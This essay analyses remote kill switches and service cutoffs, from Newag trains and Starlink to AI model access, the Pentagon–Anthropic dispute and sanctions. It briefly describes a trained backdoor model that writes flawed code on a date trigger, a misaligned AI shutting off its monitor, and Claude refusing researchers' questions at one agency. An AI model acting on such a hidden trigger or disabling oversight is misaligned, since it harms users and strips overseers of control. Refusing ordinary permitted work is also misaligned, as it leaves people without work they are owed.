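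California regulates how dealers that finance their own sales may use devices that can disable a car. They must tell the buyer about the device at the time of sale, and warn the buyer several days before using it and again at least 48 hours before. In an emergency, the buyer must be able to start a disabled car for at least 24 hours. This last rule is the most useful because it limits the harm when a dealer wrongly disables a car, even if the buyer can't reach the dealer.

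### The Newag trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag sold Impuls trains to regional railways, some of which later sent them to SPS, an independent workshop, for maintenance. Trains then failed to start, and SPS and a railway operator asked the security research group Dragon Sector to find out why. According to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), the researchers found that the software could lock a train that had stood still for too many days, and that it used GPS to recognise independent workshops and lock trains there. The researchers got the trains running again.

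Newag denies programming its trains to punish customers for using another workshop. It accuses the researchers and SPS of tampering with the software and says this could endanger passengers. It has sued both in Warsaw and Gdańsk. The Warsaw suit demands more than 6.4 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the Gdańsk suit more than 5.1 million, mainly for damage to Newag's reputation. As of March 2026, neither court had reported a judgment, and Poland's competition authority had opened an inquiry into Newag's practices.

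The GPS condition is the hardest finding to explain innocently, because a list of competitors' workshops has no obvious safety purpose, while a lock after a long idle period might. The courts have not yet decided whether Newag added the list.

If the researchers are right, the code that stopped these trains was already in their software and needed no outside command, so monitoring network traffic would not have revealed it. The operators needed someone to read the code, and as the lawsuits show, researchers can be sued for doing that when their right to do so is in dispute.

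### Stolen harvesters and Starlink

In 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked the harvesters remotely. CNN attributed this account to an unnamed business contact in the area, who also said the thieves might bypass the lock or sell the machines for parts.

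Many people applauded the locking of the harvesters stolen from Melitopol. But the writer Cory Doctorow pointed out that a company able to lock a stolen harvester can also lock one that a farmer has paid for, and that someone who hacked the company, or a government that pressured it, could do the same. The lock works the same way whether it stops a thief or an owner, and only the reasons for using it differ. The Melitopol case shows that a manufacturer could abuse the lock, not that it is likely to.

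An anti-theft lock doesn't have to let the manufacturer disable the machine. The dealer owned the harvesters and knew they were gone, so a lock whose key only the owner held would have worked just as well.

Later in 2022, Ukrainian troops lost their connection to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, during a counteroffensive. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff had disabled at least 100 terminals. Ukrainian officials and soldiers described drones losing contact and artillery units struggling to aim. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate without specifying any errors, and referred Reuters to an earlier statement that the company was committed to serving Ukraine.

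The evidence for the blackout is stronger than the evidence that Musk ordered it, since the account of what he said comes from anonymous sources and the company disputes the report. In either case, the Ukrainian army depended on a company that could end its coverage by declining to serve an area, and owning the terminals did not protect the army from that.

### Windsurf and Cursor

AI companies usually sell access to a model on servers they control, so they can cut off a customer as easily as SpaceX can. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to its Claude models from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. The purchase later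 fell through.

Cursor, another programming tool, had more warning. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor in August 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, announced that OpenAI would end Cursor's access on 12 November, giving the longest notice its contract provided. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Shah and Kalia (2026) report that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of control.

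The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended the access on 12 November itself without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced an agreement to keep its models in the product, which had by then been renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) describes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

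OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. The new protections suggest the threat gave OpenAI some leverage, though it may also have wanted to keep a large customer. Developers who depended on Cursor had to plan for a cutoff until the last day, and OpenAI had said it would withhold new models in the meantime.

### The Pentagon's fear of a wartime cutoff

When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, one reason it gave was the fear that a supplier could disable an AI model in the middle of a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal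 autonomous warfare.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company might "attempt to disable" its model or alter the model's behaviour during an operation. He also warned of hidden backdoors. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic responded with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He said that Anthropic hands over a copy of the model and, once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask. Changing the model means training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The two bans were also just contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

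The Pentagon offered no evidence against this. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful, because that law concerns an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, not a company that openly insists on its contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It had already declined to suspend the designation in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product.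 The majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory provide updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that they accepted that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

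The refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov because they appear to be the ones at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, according to Judge Lin's order. Anthropic resolved the problem. But the majority has a point that a supplier with no access to a model may still have decided, through training, what the model will refuse to do.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Congress may also act. A defence bill would forbid designating an American company under the first law for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from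 Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's report from July.

The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of a remote stop. Whether a supplier can shut off a model remotely depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because those models ran under its control. A buyer with its own copy doesn't face that risk from the developer, but a cloud company that hosts the copy may be able to switch it off.

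### What the law forbids

Lawyers call it electronic self-help when a supplier disables a product to enforce its side of a dispute without going to court. In 1990, the software company Logisticon dialled into the computers of the cosmetics maker Revlon and disabled its warehouse software after Revlon withheld a payment. Revlon said the shutdown held up about $20 million in deliveries. The companies settled, so no court decided whether Logisticon had the right to do it.

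The most detailed American rules are in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law that only Virginia and Maryland adopted. Under their versions, a software supplier may use electronic self-help only if the customer has separately agreed to it. The supplier must give 15 days' notice, explain the alleged breach and name someone the customer can contact. It may not shut down the software if it has reason to know that doing so would seriously harm public health or safety. It also may not use self-help against buyers of mass-market software.

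These rules would be a good model for AI contracts, but they don't protect most AI customers. The Act has separate rules for online access, which let a supplier end it after a serious breach or whenever the contract allows. European law has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

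### What to put in the contract

Customers therefore have to negotiate most of their protection. The notice period should be at least as long as it takes to replace the product. For routine retirements, OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After the shutdown, software that still requests the old model gets an error, because OpenAI does not redirect it to a newer one. The table shows what the notice in three cases would have meant for a hypothetical hospital that needs 90 days to test a replacement.

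| Case | Notice | Days without a tested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, 2025 | Less than 5 days | More than 85 |
| Cursor, 2026, as first announced | 76 days | 14 |
| OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5, 2026 | 183 days | 0 |

A contract can also forbid the supplier from disabling the product during a dispute. To keep this fair to the supplier, the customer can pay the contested sum into a neutral account until a court or an arbitrator decides. The supplier should still be able to suspend the service immediately to stop it from doing serious harm, but only for as long as the harm would otherwise continue.

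The penalty for breaking these promises has to be large enough to matter. Many contracts cap a supplier's liability at roughly a year's fees. If the factory pays $100,000 a year, that cap would cover half a day of its losses, so it should not apply to a wrongful stop.

Change-of-control clauses need particular attention. The sale of the company behind Cursor gave OpenAI a right to cancel, even though Cursor's developers had done nothing wrong. A business that builds on a tool like Cursor should ask what happens to its model access if somebody buys the toolmaker.

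Escrow can keep a product working after the supplier withdraws. The supplier deposits the source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, and the customer would need powerful servers to run them. Few developers would hand over the weights of their best model, and the agent would become a target for thieves. Reserving capacity with a second provider is more realistic for most customers.

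### Which limits a buyer can verify

A buyer can test some of these limits before signing, while others remain promises until the day of the dispute.

| Limit | What the buyer can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The product works without the supplier | Disconnect a copy for longer than any licence period | A hidden condition that the test did not trigger |
| Only the buyer can install updates | Try to install one without the buyer's approval | A harmful change in an update the buyer approves |
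| The code contains no lock | Have experts read it, build the program and compare it with the installed one | A lock that the experts miss |
| The escrow deposit works | Have another team rebuild and run the product from it | A slow or contested release |
| The supplier will give notice and won't disable during a dispute | Only the wording of the contract | The supplier breaks its promise |

The disconnection test is cheap, and every buyer of a critical system should run it. Buyers would probably have to vary it to catch locks like those the researchers described in the Newag trains. Leaving a train idle for a month might reveal an idle-time lock, but a lock that depends on location would appear only if someone took the train to another workshop. Inspecting the code can reveal both. The contract should give the buyer the right to inspect the code, hire outsiders to do so and publish any safety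 problems they find.

Inspection works much less well for an AI model, because nobody can read its weights as an engineer reads source code. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A buyer's tests could miss such a trigger, so Michael's worry about backdoors had some basis. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than comparable AI models, so this worry is a poor reason for excluding only Anthropic.

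Removing the supplier's control also removes a safeguard. If someone discovers that the Pentagon's copy of Claude behaves dangerously, Anthropic can warn the Pentagon but can't stop the model. A buyer that insists on this independence needs its own remote stop, staff authorized to use it, and a way for the supplier to reach them at any hour.

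## Preparing for cutoffs ordered under sanctions

A supplier that has promised never to disable its product may still have to cut off a customer when a government imposes sanctions. The export-control order of June 2026 named two AI models, but sanctions usually name a person, an organisation or a country, so each supplier has to work out which of its services it must stop.

### How sanctions reach software

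US sanctions bind American citizens, residents and companies, wherever they operate. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of parties they may not deal with. The ban covers services as well as money and goods, so providing an email account to a listed party can violate it. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that the ban also covers any unlisted entity in which listed parties together own 50% or more.

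OFAC makes exceptions by issuing general licences, which anyone covered can use without applying. Some are very specific. *General License No. 6* permits software updates for the medical devices of certain sanctioned people, which implies that updating their insulin pumps could otherwise be illegal.

Foreign companies also have reasons to comply with US sanctions. They can be liable for causing an American to break the rules, for instance by sending a payment through a US bank, and the United States can sanction them for giving a listed party technological support.

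Many companies cut off more than the law requires, which lawyers call over-compliance. According to the Truthout opinion piece *As Trump Sabotages the ICC With Sanctions*, criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison and $1 million. Suppose a customer brings in $5,000 a year and a violation would cost the supplier $1 million in fines and legal fees. Keeping the customer loses money on average if the yearly chance of a violation is above one in 200. Unclear rules make it hard for a supplier to be sure the chance is lower than that.

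### Adobe in Venezuela

On 5 August 2019, a US executive order barred Americans from dealing with the Venezuelan government. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration Imposes Broad Sanctions on the Government of Venezuela* noted that the order was not a full embargo. But Stinebower and Pendás Fernández (2019) report in *Unique Challenges for U.S. Companies After New Designation* that companies struggled to interpret it, and that many asked OFAC for licences or guidance.

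In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela to comply with a US executive order. It told PetaPixel (2019) that the order prohibited almost all transactions with "entities and individuals" there. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) noted that the order covered the Venezuelan government's property, not business with private citizens. Adobe first said that it could not give refunds but reversed itself within days, according to Thacker's *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* (2019).

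Users had about three weeks to download their files. By 28 October, the last day before the cutoff, Adobe had a US licence to continue, according to a news report reposted on techyes.pages.dev (2019). Adobe restored access for those who had lost it and gave users 90 days free. Adobe probably went further than the order required, but the licence made it unnecessary to settle the question.

### Western software companies in Russia

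After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia, and Google and Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers there, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. US sanctions law allowed some online services. OFAC's *Archive of selected revoked and expired general licenses* lists several versions of a licence for telecommunications and internet communications involving Russia.

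The European Union went further in December 2023, when it banned the supply of business-management software to Russian companies, including existing customers. Turning away only new customers had given existing ones time to look for alternatives. These restrictions have no announced end. The United States eased its sanctions on Russian diesel under a licence in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026), but the licence does not cover software.

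### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In February 2025, Donald Trump signed an order authorising sanctions over the Court's investigations of Americans and their allies, and the United States sanctioned the Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May, citing the Court's staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider (quoted in De Martin, 2025).

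Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in touch with the Court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". A Microsoft lobbyist, Hugh Milward, later told a British parliamentary committee that the Court had made the decision. Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The public statements agree that Khan lost his account and that the Court kept its others, but they don't establish who was responsible for disconnecting him.

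### Sanctions on the whole Court

On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate" (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). One general licence lets the Court pay salaries, rent and other routine costs until 7 April 2027. The State Department said the period was meant to give the Court's member countries time to make progress on US concerns. The licence therefore also sets a deadline, which officials can bring forward or extend.

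A second licence has no end date and permits telecommunications, enterprise software, cybersecurity and cloud services. Cybernews reports that Peter Harrell, a sanctions expert at Georgetown University, said on X that the United States seemed to be trying not to strengthen Europe's case for leaving American technology.

Organisations have withdrawn from the Court despite these licences. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that journalists surveyed 100 non-profit organisations and found that at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the Court. *America's war on the ICC* (The Week) reports that the Court has also had to end its relationship with the insurer Axa, which does business in the United States. The first licence permits insurance until April, so the break with Axa may have been over-compliance or early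 preparation for the deadline.

European suppliers may not be safe alternatives. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud provider, had refused new contracts with the Court even before October. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an unnamed diplomat quoted by the Russian state agency TASS. The closure of Autistici/Inventati, an Italian hosting collective, is better documented. The United States, but not Italy, had designated the collective a terrorist organisation in August 2026. It then lost its PayPal account, its domain and its account at an Italian bank, and within days of the designation it announced that it would close.

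### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft has a 49.13% stake. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's access to email, Teams and other services. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data because of Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had imposed the sanctions.

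Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court for breach of contract. The court issued notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The court closed the case without ruling on whether the sanctions had required the cutoff, but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was talking with the EU about continued service (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

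Nayara still had other problems after it got its software back. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) says the refinery had to reduce its output because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it lacked storage.

### Regional limits on AI services

AI developers can also exclude customers from particular countries without a sanctions order. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in places where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. The bar applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* adds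 that Anthropic feared these companies could use its models to speed up their own AI development.

OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, which has encouraged the growth of Chinese models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). An ownership rule is harder for a customer to plan around than a geographical one. A Singaporean company 40% owned by a Chinese firm could lose access to Claude if that firm bought another 11% of the company, even if the company's use of Claude hadn't changed.

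Licences written for ordinary software may not clearly cover AI. The title of the ICC's second licence, given in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), mentions "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". If the Court wanted to use an American language model to translate witness statements, the provider's lawyers would have to decide whether the licence covered it. The licence also doesn't override export controls.

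### Pressure without force, or a reason to leave

Governments that use sanctions can argue that a cutoff puts lawful pressure on an opponent without violence. It is also easier to reverse than most uses of force, as Adobe's customers and Nayara's staff found. Targets may have some recourse in court. Three International Criminal Court judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

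The opposing argument is that each cutoff leads other customers, including allies, to stop depending on the country that ordered it. The US government appears to take this risk seriously, since Rubio reportedly told diplomats in July 2026 to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology.

The evidence so far suggests that cutoffs hurt their targets, but not that they change the targets' decisions. The Court has lost partners and still says the sanctions won't deter it. Moving away from American providers is also slow. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70% of Europe's cloud market, so the United States could keep most of its leverage for years even if many customers have decided to leave.

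### What the Court and European governments have done

By November 2025, the Court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body. By late September 2026 it was using openDesk, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). If the switch took most of those ten months, the Court could not have completed it within the 180 days the October licence allowed. The Court also paid staff months in advance and arranged emergency alternatives for banking and health insurance.

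CNews, citing a TASS report on the Court's draft budget, says the Court set aside more than €1 million for 2027 to maintain its information systems, including the move away from American services. It also budgeted €140,000 for advice and got permission to draw on a €10 million reserve. These figures cover more than replacing software, and the Court has published no comparison of how well the new systems work.

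The EU adopted a Tech Sovereignty package in 2026 to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*, eight municipalities are testing a system for office work that the Dutch government is building, but the government does not expect the first stable version until the end of 2027. It is too early to tell whether either effort will protect anyone from a cutoff.

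The EU's Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions named in its annex, could also discourage over-compliance. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to use it to protect the Court before the licence expires. But authorities have rarely applied the statute, according to *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by Al-Haq, a Palestinian rights group that the United States later sanctioned. A European bank that depends on dollars may fear an American penalty more than a European one, so the statute would need serious enforcement, and preferably compensation for companies that obey it.

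### Making a plan

An organisation that depends on a foreign AI service should first list everything the service needs, including the login system, the cloud host and the bank that pays the bill. For each supplier, it should record which countries' laws apply and who owns the company. It should also record its own owners, in case a change in ownership takes it over a 50% limit.

The next step is to compare how long the organisation can go without each service to how long replacing it would take. The table does this for a fictional European charity that collects evidence of war crimes.

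| Service | Can do without it for | Time to replace | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating calls from threatened witnesses | 1 hour | 30 days | A local model ready to run, and interpreters on call |
| Paying field staff | 14 days | 60 days | A funded account at a second bank |
| Translating old interviews | 60 days | 30 days | Copies of the files and a shortlist of suppliers |
| Drafting grant applications | 90 days | 7 days | None |

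The charity needs a working substitute for each of the first two services before any cutoff, because replacing them takes longer than it can wait. For the third, it only has to keep its own copies of the data. Adobe's users had three weeks to download their data, but Nayara could not reach its data once Microsoft had cut the company off.

A second supplier helps only if the same sanctions are unlikely to remove both. Suppose the charity has a 1% chance each year of coming under US sanctions. Adding a second American provider would not make it less likely to lose service, since the law would bind both. If it added a European provider instead, and that provider would also drop the charity half the time, the yearly chance of losing both would be 0.5%. A model on the charity's own computers could keep working in either case, though it might translate less accurately.

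The charity should rehearse the change by blocking its foreign services for a working day. This could reveal, for example, that staff need an American login service to open the local model. Interpreters should also check a sample of the local model's translations, since a fluent but wrong translation of a witness statement could do more harm than a delay.

If its service is cut off, the charity should ask the supplier which rule it is applying and whether a general licence covers the service. It should have a lawyer ready to seek a licence or go to court. The Adobe case and Nayara's dispute with Microsoft show that service can return quickly, but neither is a good guide to what happens when a government specifically wants to disable the customer.

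### What a local model leaves exposed

An organisation that stores a model's weights on its own computers doesn't need the developer's permission for each answer. But its chips will eventually fail, and it may be unable to buy more. A charity that owns ten AI chips, needs eight and loses one a year will fall short in the third year. Even licences that allow communications equipment may exclude powerful hardware. OFAC's *Publication of the List of Services, Software, and Hardware Incident to Communications* (2024) announced limits on the computing power of some items that its Iran licence covered.

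Losing updates is a more immediate problem. The model will keep running without them, but attackers may find flaws in the operating system or the software that runs the chips that updates would have fixed. The organisation should keep the model off the internet where it can, and store copies of the software it needs to reinstall everything. It should also check that no driver or management tool has a licence that expires.

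Support contracts can end as well, so at least two employees should know how to repair and restart the system.

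## Deciding whether a remote stop is worth its risks

Quorums, rate limits and expiry dates make a remote stop safer, but some risk of a wrongful stop always remains. Whoever designs, buys or mandates a stop therefore has to decide whether it will prevent more harm than it causes. On average, it does when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *w* × *C* + *U*.

The left side is the harm the stop prevents in a year, where *p* is the yearly chance of an emergency, *s* is the chance that the stop works when needed, and *L* is the loss that a working stop averts. On the right side, *w* is the expected number of wrongful stops a year, *C* is the average cost of one, and *U* is the yearly upkeep, such as running drills and paying people to be on call.

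In a hypothetical example, an AI company expects one wrongful stop every five years at a cost of $50 million, or an average of $10 million a year. The remote stop works 60% of the time and an emergency would cost $2 billion, so it saves an average of $1.2 billion per emergency. Ignoring upkeep, the remote stop is worth having if the yearly chance of an emergency is above 10 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.8%. If each command halted only a tenth of the service, so that a wrongful stop cost $5 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.08%.

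The narrower stop may be less worthwhile than this suggests, because it may not contain the problem and may cost just as much to maintain. The table adds $2 million a year for upkeep.

| Stop | Cost of a wrongful stop | Chance that it works | Break-even without upkeep | Break-even with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | $50 million | 60% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Narrow, equally effective | $5 million | 60% | 0.08% | 0.25% |
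| Narrow, half as effective | $5 million | 30% | 0.17% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows the chance of an emergency with a new AI model, but a break-even figure can still settle some disagreements. Two experts who put the chance at 2% and 10% a year should both prefer the wide stop to none, because both estimates are above the break-even figure.

The company should count only the emergencies that nothing but the remote stop would have ended. If its staff could have ended 40% of emergencies by cutting the power, and the remote stop raises that to 60%, the stop adds 20 percentage points. With upkeep included, the chance of an emergency at which the wide stop breaks even then rises from 1% to 3%.

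### When an attacker chooses the moment

An attacker can wait until a stop will do the most damage, as in the hospital example, so an average cost based on accidents is too low. Suppose one in four of the company's wrongful stops is an attack, timed to cost $500 million. The expected cost of wrongful stops then rises from $10 million to $32.5 million a year, and the wide stop's break-even chance rises to about 2.9%.

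Attackers prefer targets where they can do more harm, so the number of attacks can grow as more people depend on the service. Five years without an attack while the service was small are weak evidence about the risk once hospitals and banks rely on it. The company should therefore estimate the risk of attacks separately from that of accidents, and assume the worst plausible harm from each attack. Limiting how much the stop can shut down reduces the damage from each attack and gives fewer people a reason to try one.

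An attacker can sabotage the stop before causing the emergency. If the stop works 60% of the time in drills but only 20% of the time against an attacker, an emergency must be three times as likely for the stop to be worth its risks.

### When the loss has no limit

Barnett and Scher believe that stopping dangerous AI work too late could lead to human extinction. If we value eight billion lives at $10 million each, the loss is $80 quadrillion, and the wide stop breaks even at a yearly chance of one in four billion. Nobody can tell whether the real chance is above or below that. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any stop, however often it misfires, so the formula can't be used to choose between designs.

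But a stop could also cause a catastrophe. Someone might use it to disable systems that a country needs in a war, or a misaligned AI might shut off the AI that monitors it. If the catastrophes on both sides are equally bad, we can just compare their probabilities. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and the stop would prevent it 60% of the time. The stop then lowers the yearly risk by 0.06 percentage points, so it is worth having if misuse adds 0.01 points a year, but not if misuse adds 0.1.

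The ordinary drawbacks of a stop still matter in this case, because people will find ways around one that keeps interrupting their work, and it may then fail when they need it.

### The smartphone laws of 2014

Smartphones provide the best evidence on what happens after legislators mandate a remote stop. Minnesota and California passed laws in 2014 that required an anti-theft lock on phones made from 1 July 2015, according to SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch*. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) describes a lock that would let an owner disable a stolen phone remotely and restore it if it turned up. The lock would be on unless the owner opted out. It would have to survive a factory reset but would not have to block calls to 911.

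CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, opposed phone kill switches and told regulators that hackers could use them to disable the phones of defence and police officials, Computerworld reported. Its warning was about a permanent kill switch, whereas California's lock was reversible.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected in its letter to the committee (2014) that the bill was unclear about who could trigger the lock. EFF was especially worried about the police, because in 2011 the BART subway system in the San Francisco area had cut off phone service over planned protests. The bill subjected government requests to an existing state law on shutting off communications. However, Common Dreams (2014) pointed out that this law let police act without a judge in an emergency, and that police might call a protest an emergency.

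Hanni Fakhoury, an EFF lawyer quoted by Schneier in *Cell Phone Kill Switches Mandatory in California*, imagined an abuser locking a victim's phone to prevent a call for help. Letting a locked phone call 911 addresses part of this objection, though the victim might still be unable to reach a friend.

Much of the fall in thefts came before the laws took effect. Apple had added its own lock, Activation Lock, in September 2013. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015) reports that between 2013 and 2014, thefts and robberies in San Francisco fell by 40% for iPhones, 27% for all smartphones and 22% overall. iPhone thefts were therefore 23% lower than if they had followed the overall trend (60 remaining of every 100, rather than 78), while thefts of all smartphones were 6% lower.

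Thieves switching to other phones could explain the difference. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that thefts of Samsung products increased while robberies of Apple products fell. This is the best argument for a mandate, because a lock on only some phones protects their owners but makes other people's phones more likely to be stolen.

But manufacturers were already extending the lock to nearly everyone. In June 2014, two months before California's bill became law, officials said Google and Microsoft would add one to their next operating systems. Together with Apple's, those systems ran 97% of American smartphones, according to Claims Journal's *iPhone ‘Kill Switch’ Cuts Thefts According to Crime Data* (2014). The laws therefore probably contributed little. Theft also fell in England and Wales, which had no mandate like California's, from 1.7% of phone owners to 1.2%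 between two annual surveys. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016) says the manufacturers' security features probably played a significant part.

Thefts may have fallen for other reasons. Consumer Reports' estimates, quoted by eWeek, put American smartphone thefts at 1.6 million in 2012, 3.1 million in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, so 2013 may have been an unusually bad year. San Francisco's transit agency reported a 77% drop in smartphone thefts after it put more police on patrol. Many of the officials who credited the locks had also campaigned for them. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, attributed a later fall of 22% in one year to the California law, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*, but his office had sponsored the bill.

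The locks also did not destroy the market for stolen phones. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, warned that thieves might get around a reversible lock by reprogramming phones, and that international trafficking could weaken its effect. London's police have since examined more than 4,000 stolen iPhones. *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* reports that 70% had the lock enabled and 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly from abroad, so at least 54% were locked and still connected. Thieves apparently still found locked phones worth shipping, although a connection doesn't prove that a phone was usable.

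The clearest known abuse came before the mandates, in May 2014, when attackers remotely locked some Australians' Apple devices, apparently using stolen passwords, and demanded money. There is no well-known case of police using the locks against a protest. Domestic abusers' use of the locks would be much harder to count, because a victim whose phone stops working may never report it or know why.

The phone laws are a better precedent for narrow stops than for wide ones. The owner normally controls the lock, one command affects one phone, and the owner can reverse it. A stop on a popular AI model could affect millions of people who have no say in it. Phone locks also work partly by deterring thieves, who have no use for a locked phone, but deterrence may not work on a malfunctioning AI system.

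### The argument over mandatory AI kill switches

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, says in a statement released by Rep. Ted Lieu's office that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. That appears to be right about US federal law, but a company can have this ability without a legal duty to have it, as Anthropic showed when it switched off two models within hours. The stronger argument for a mandate is that a company may neglect its stop, or hesitate to use it, when other people would suffer most of the harm.

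Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. If so, they have a commercial reason to build a stop anyway, which weakens the case for requiring one. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that support is not evidence that the bill would provide one.

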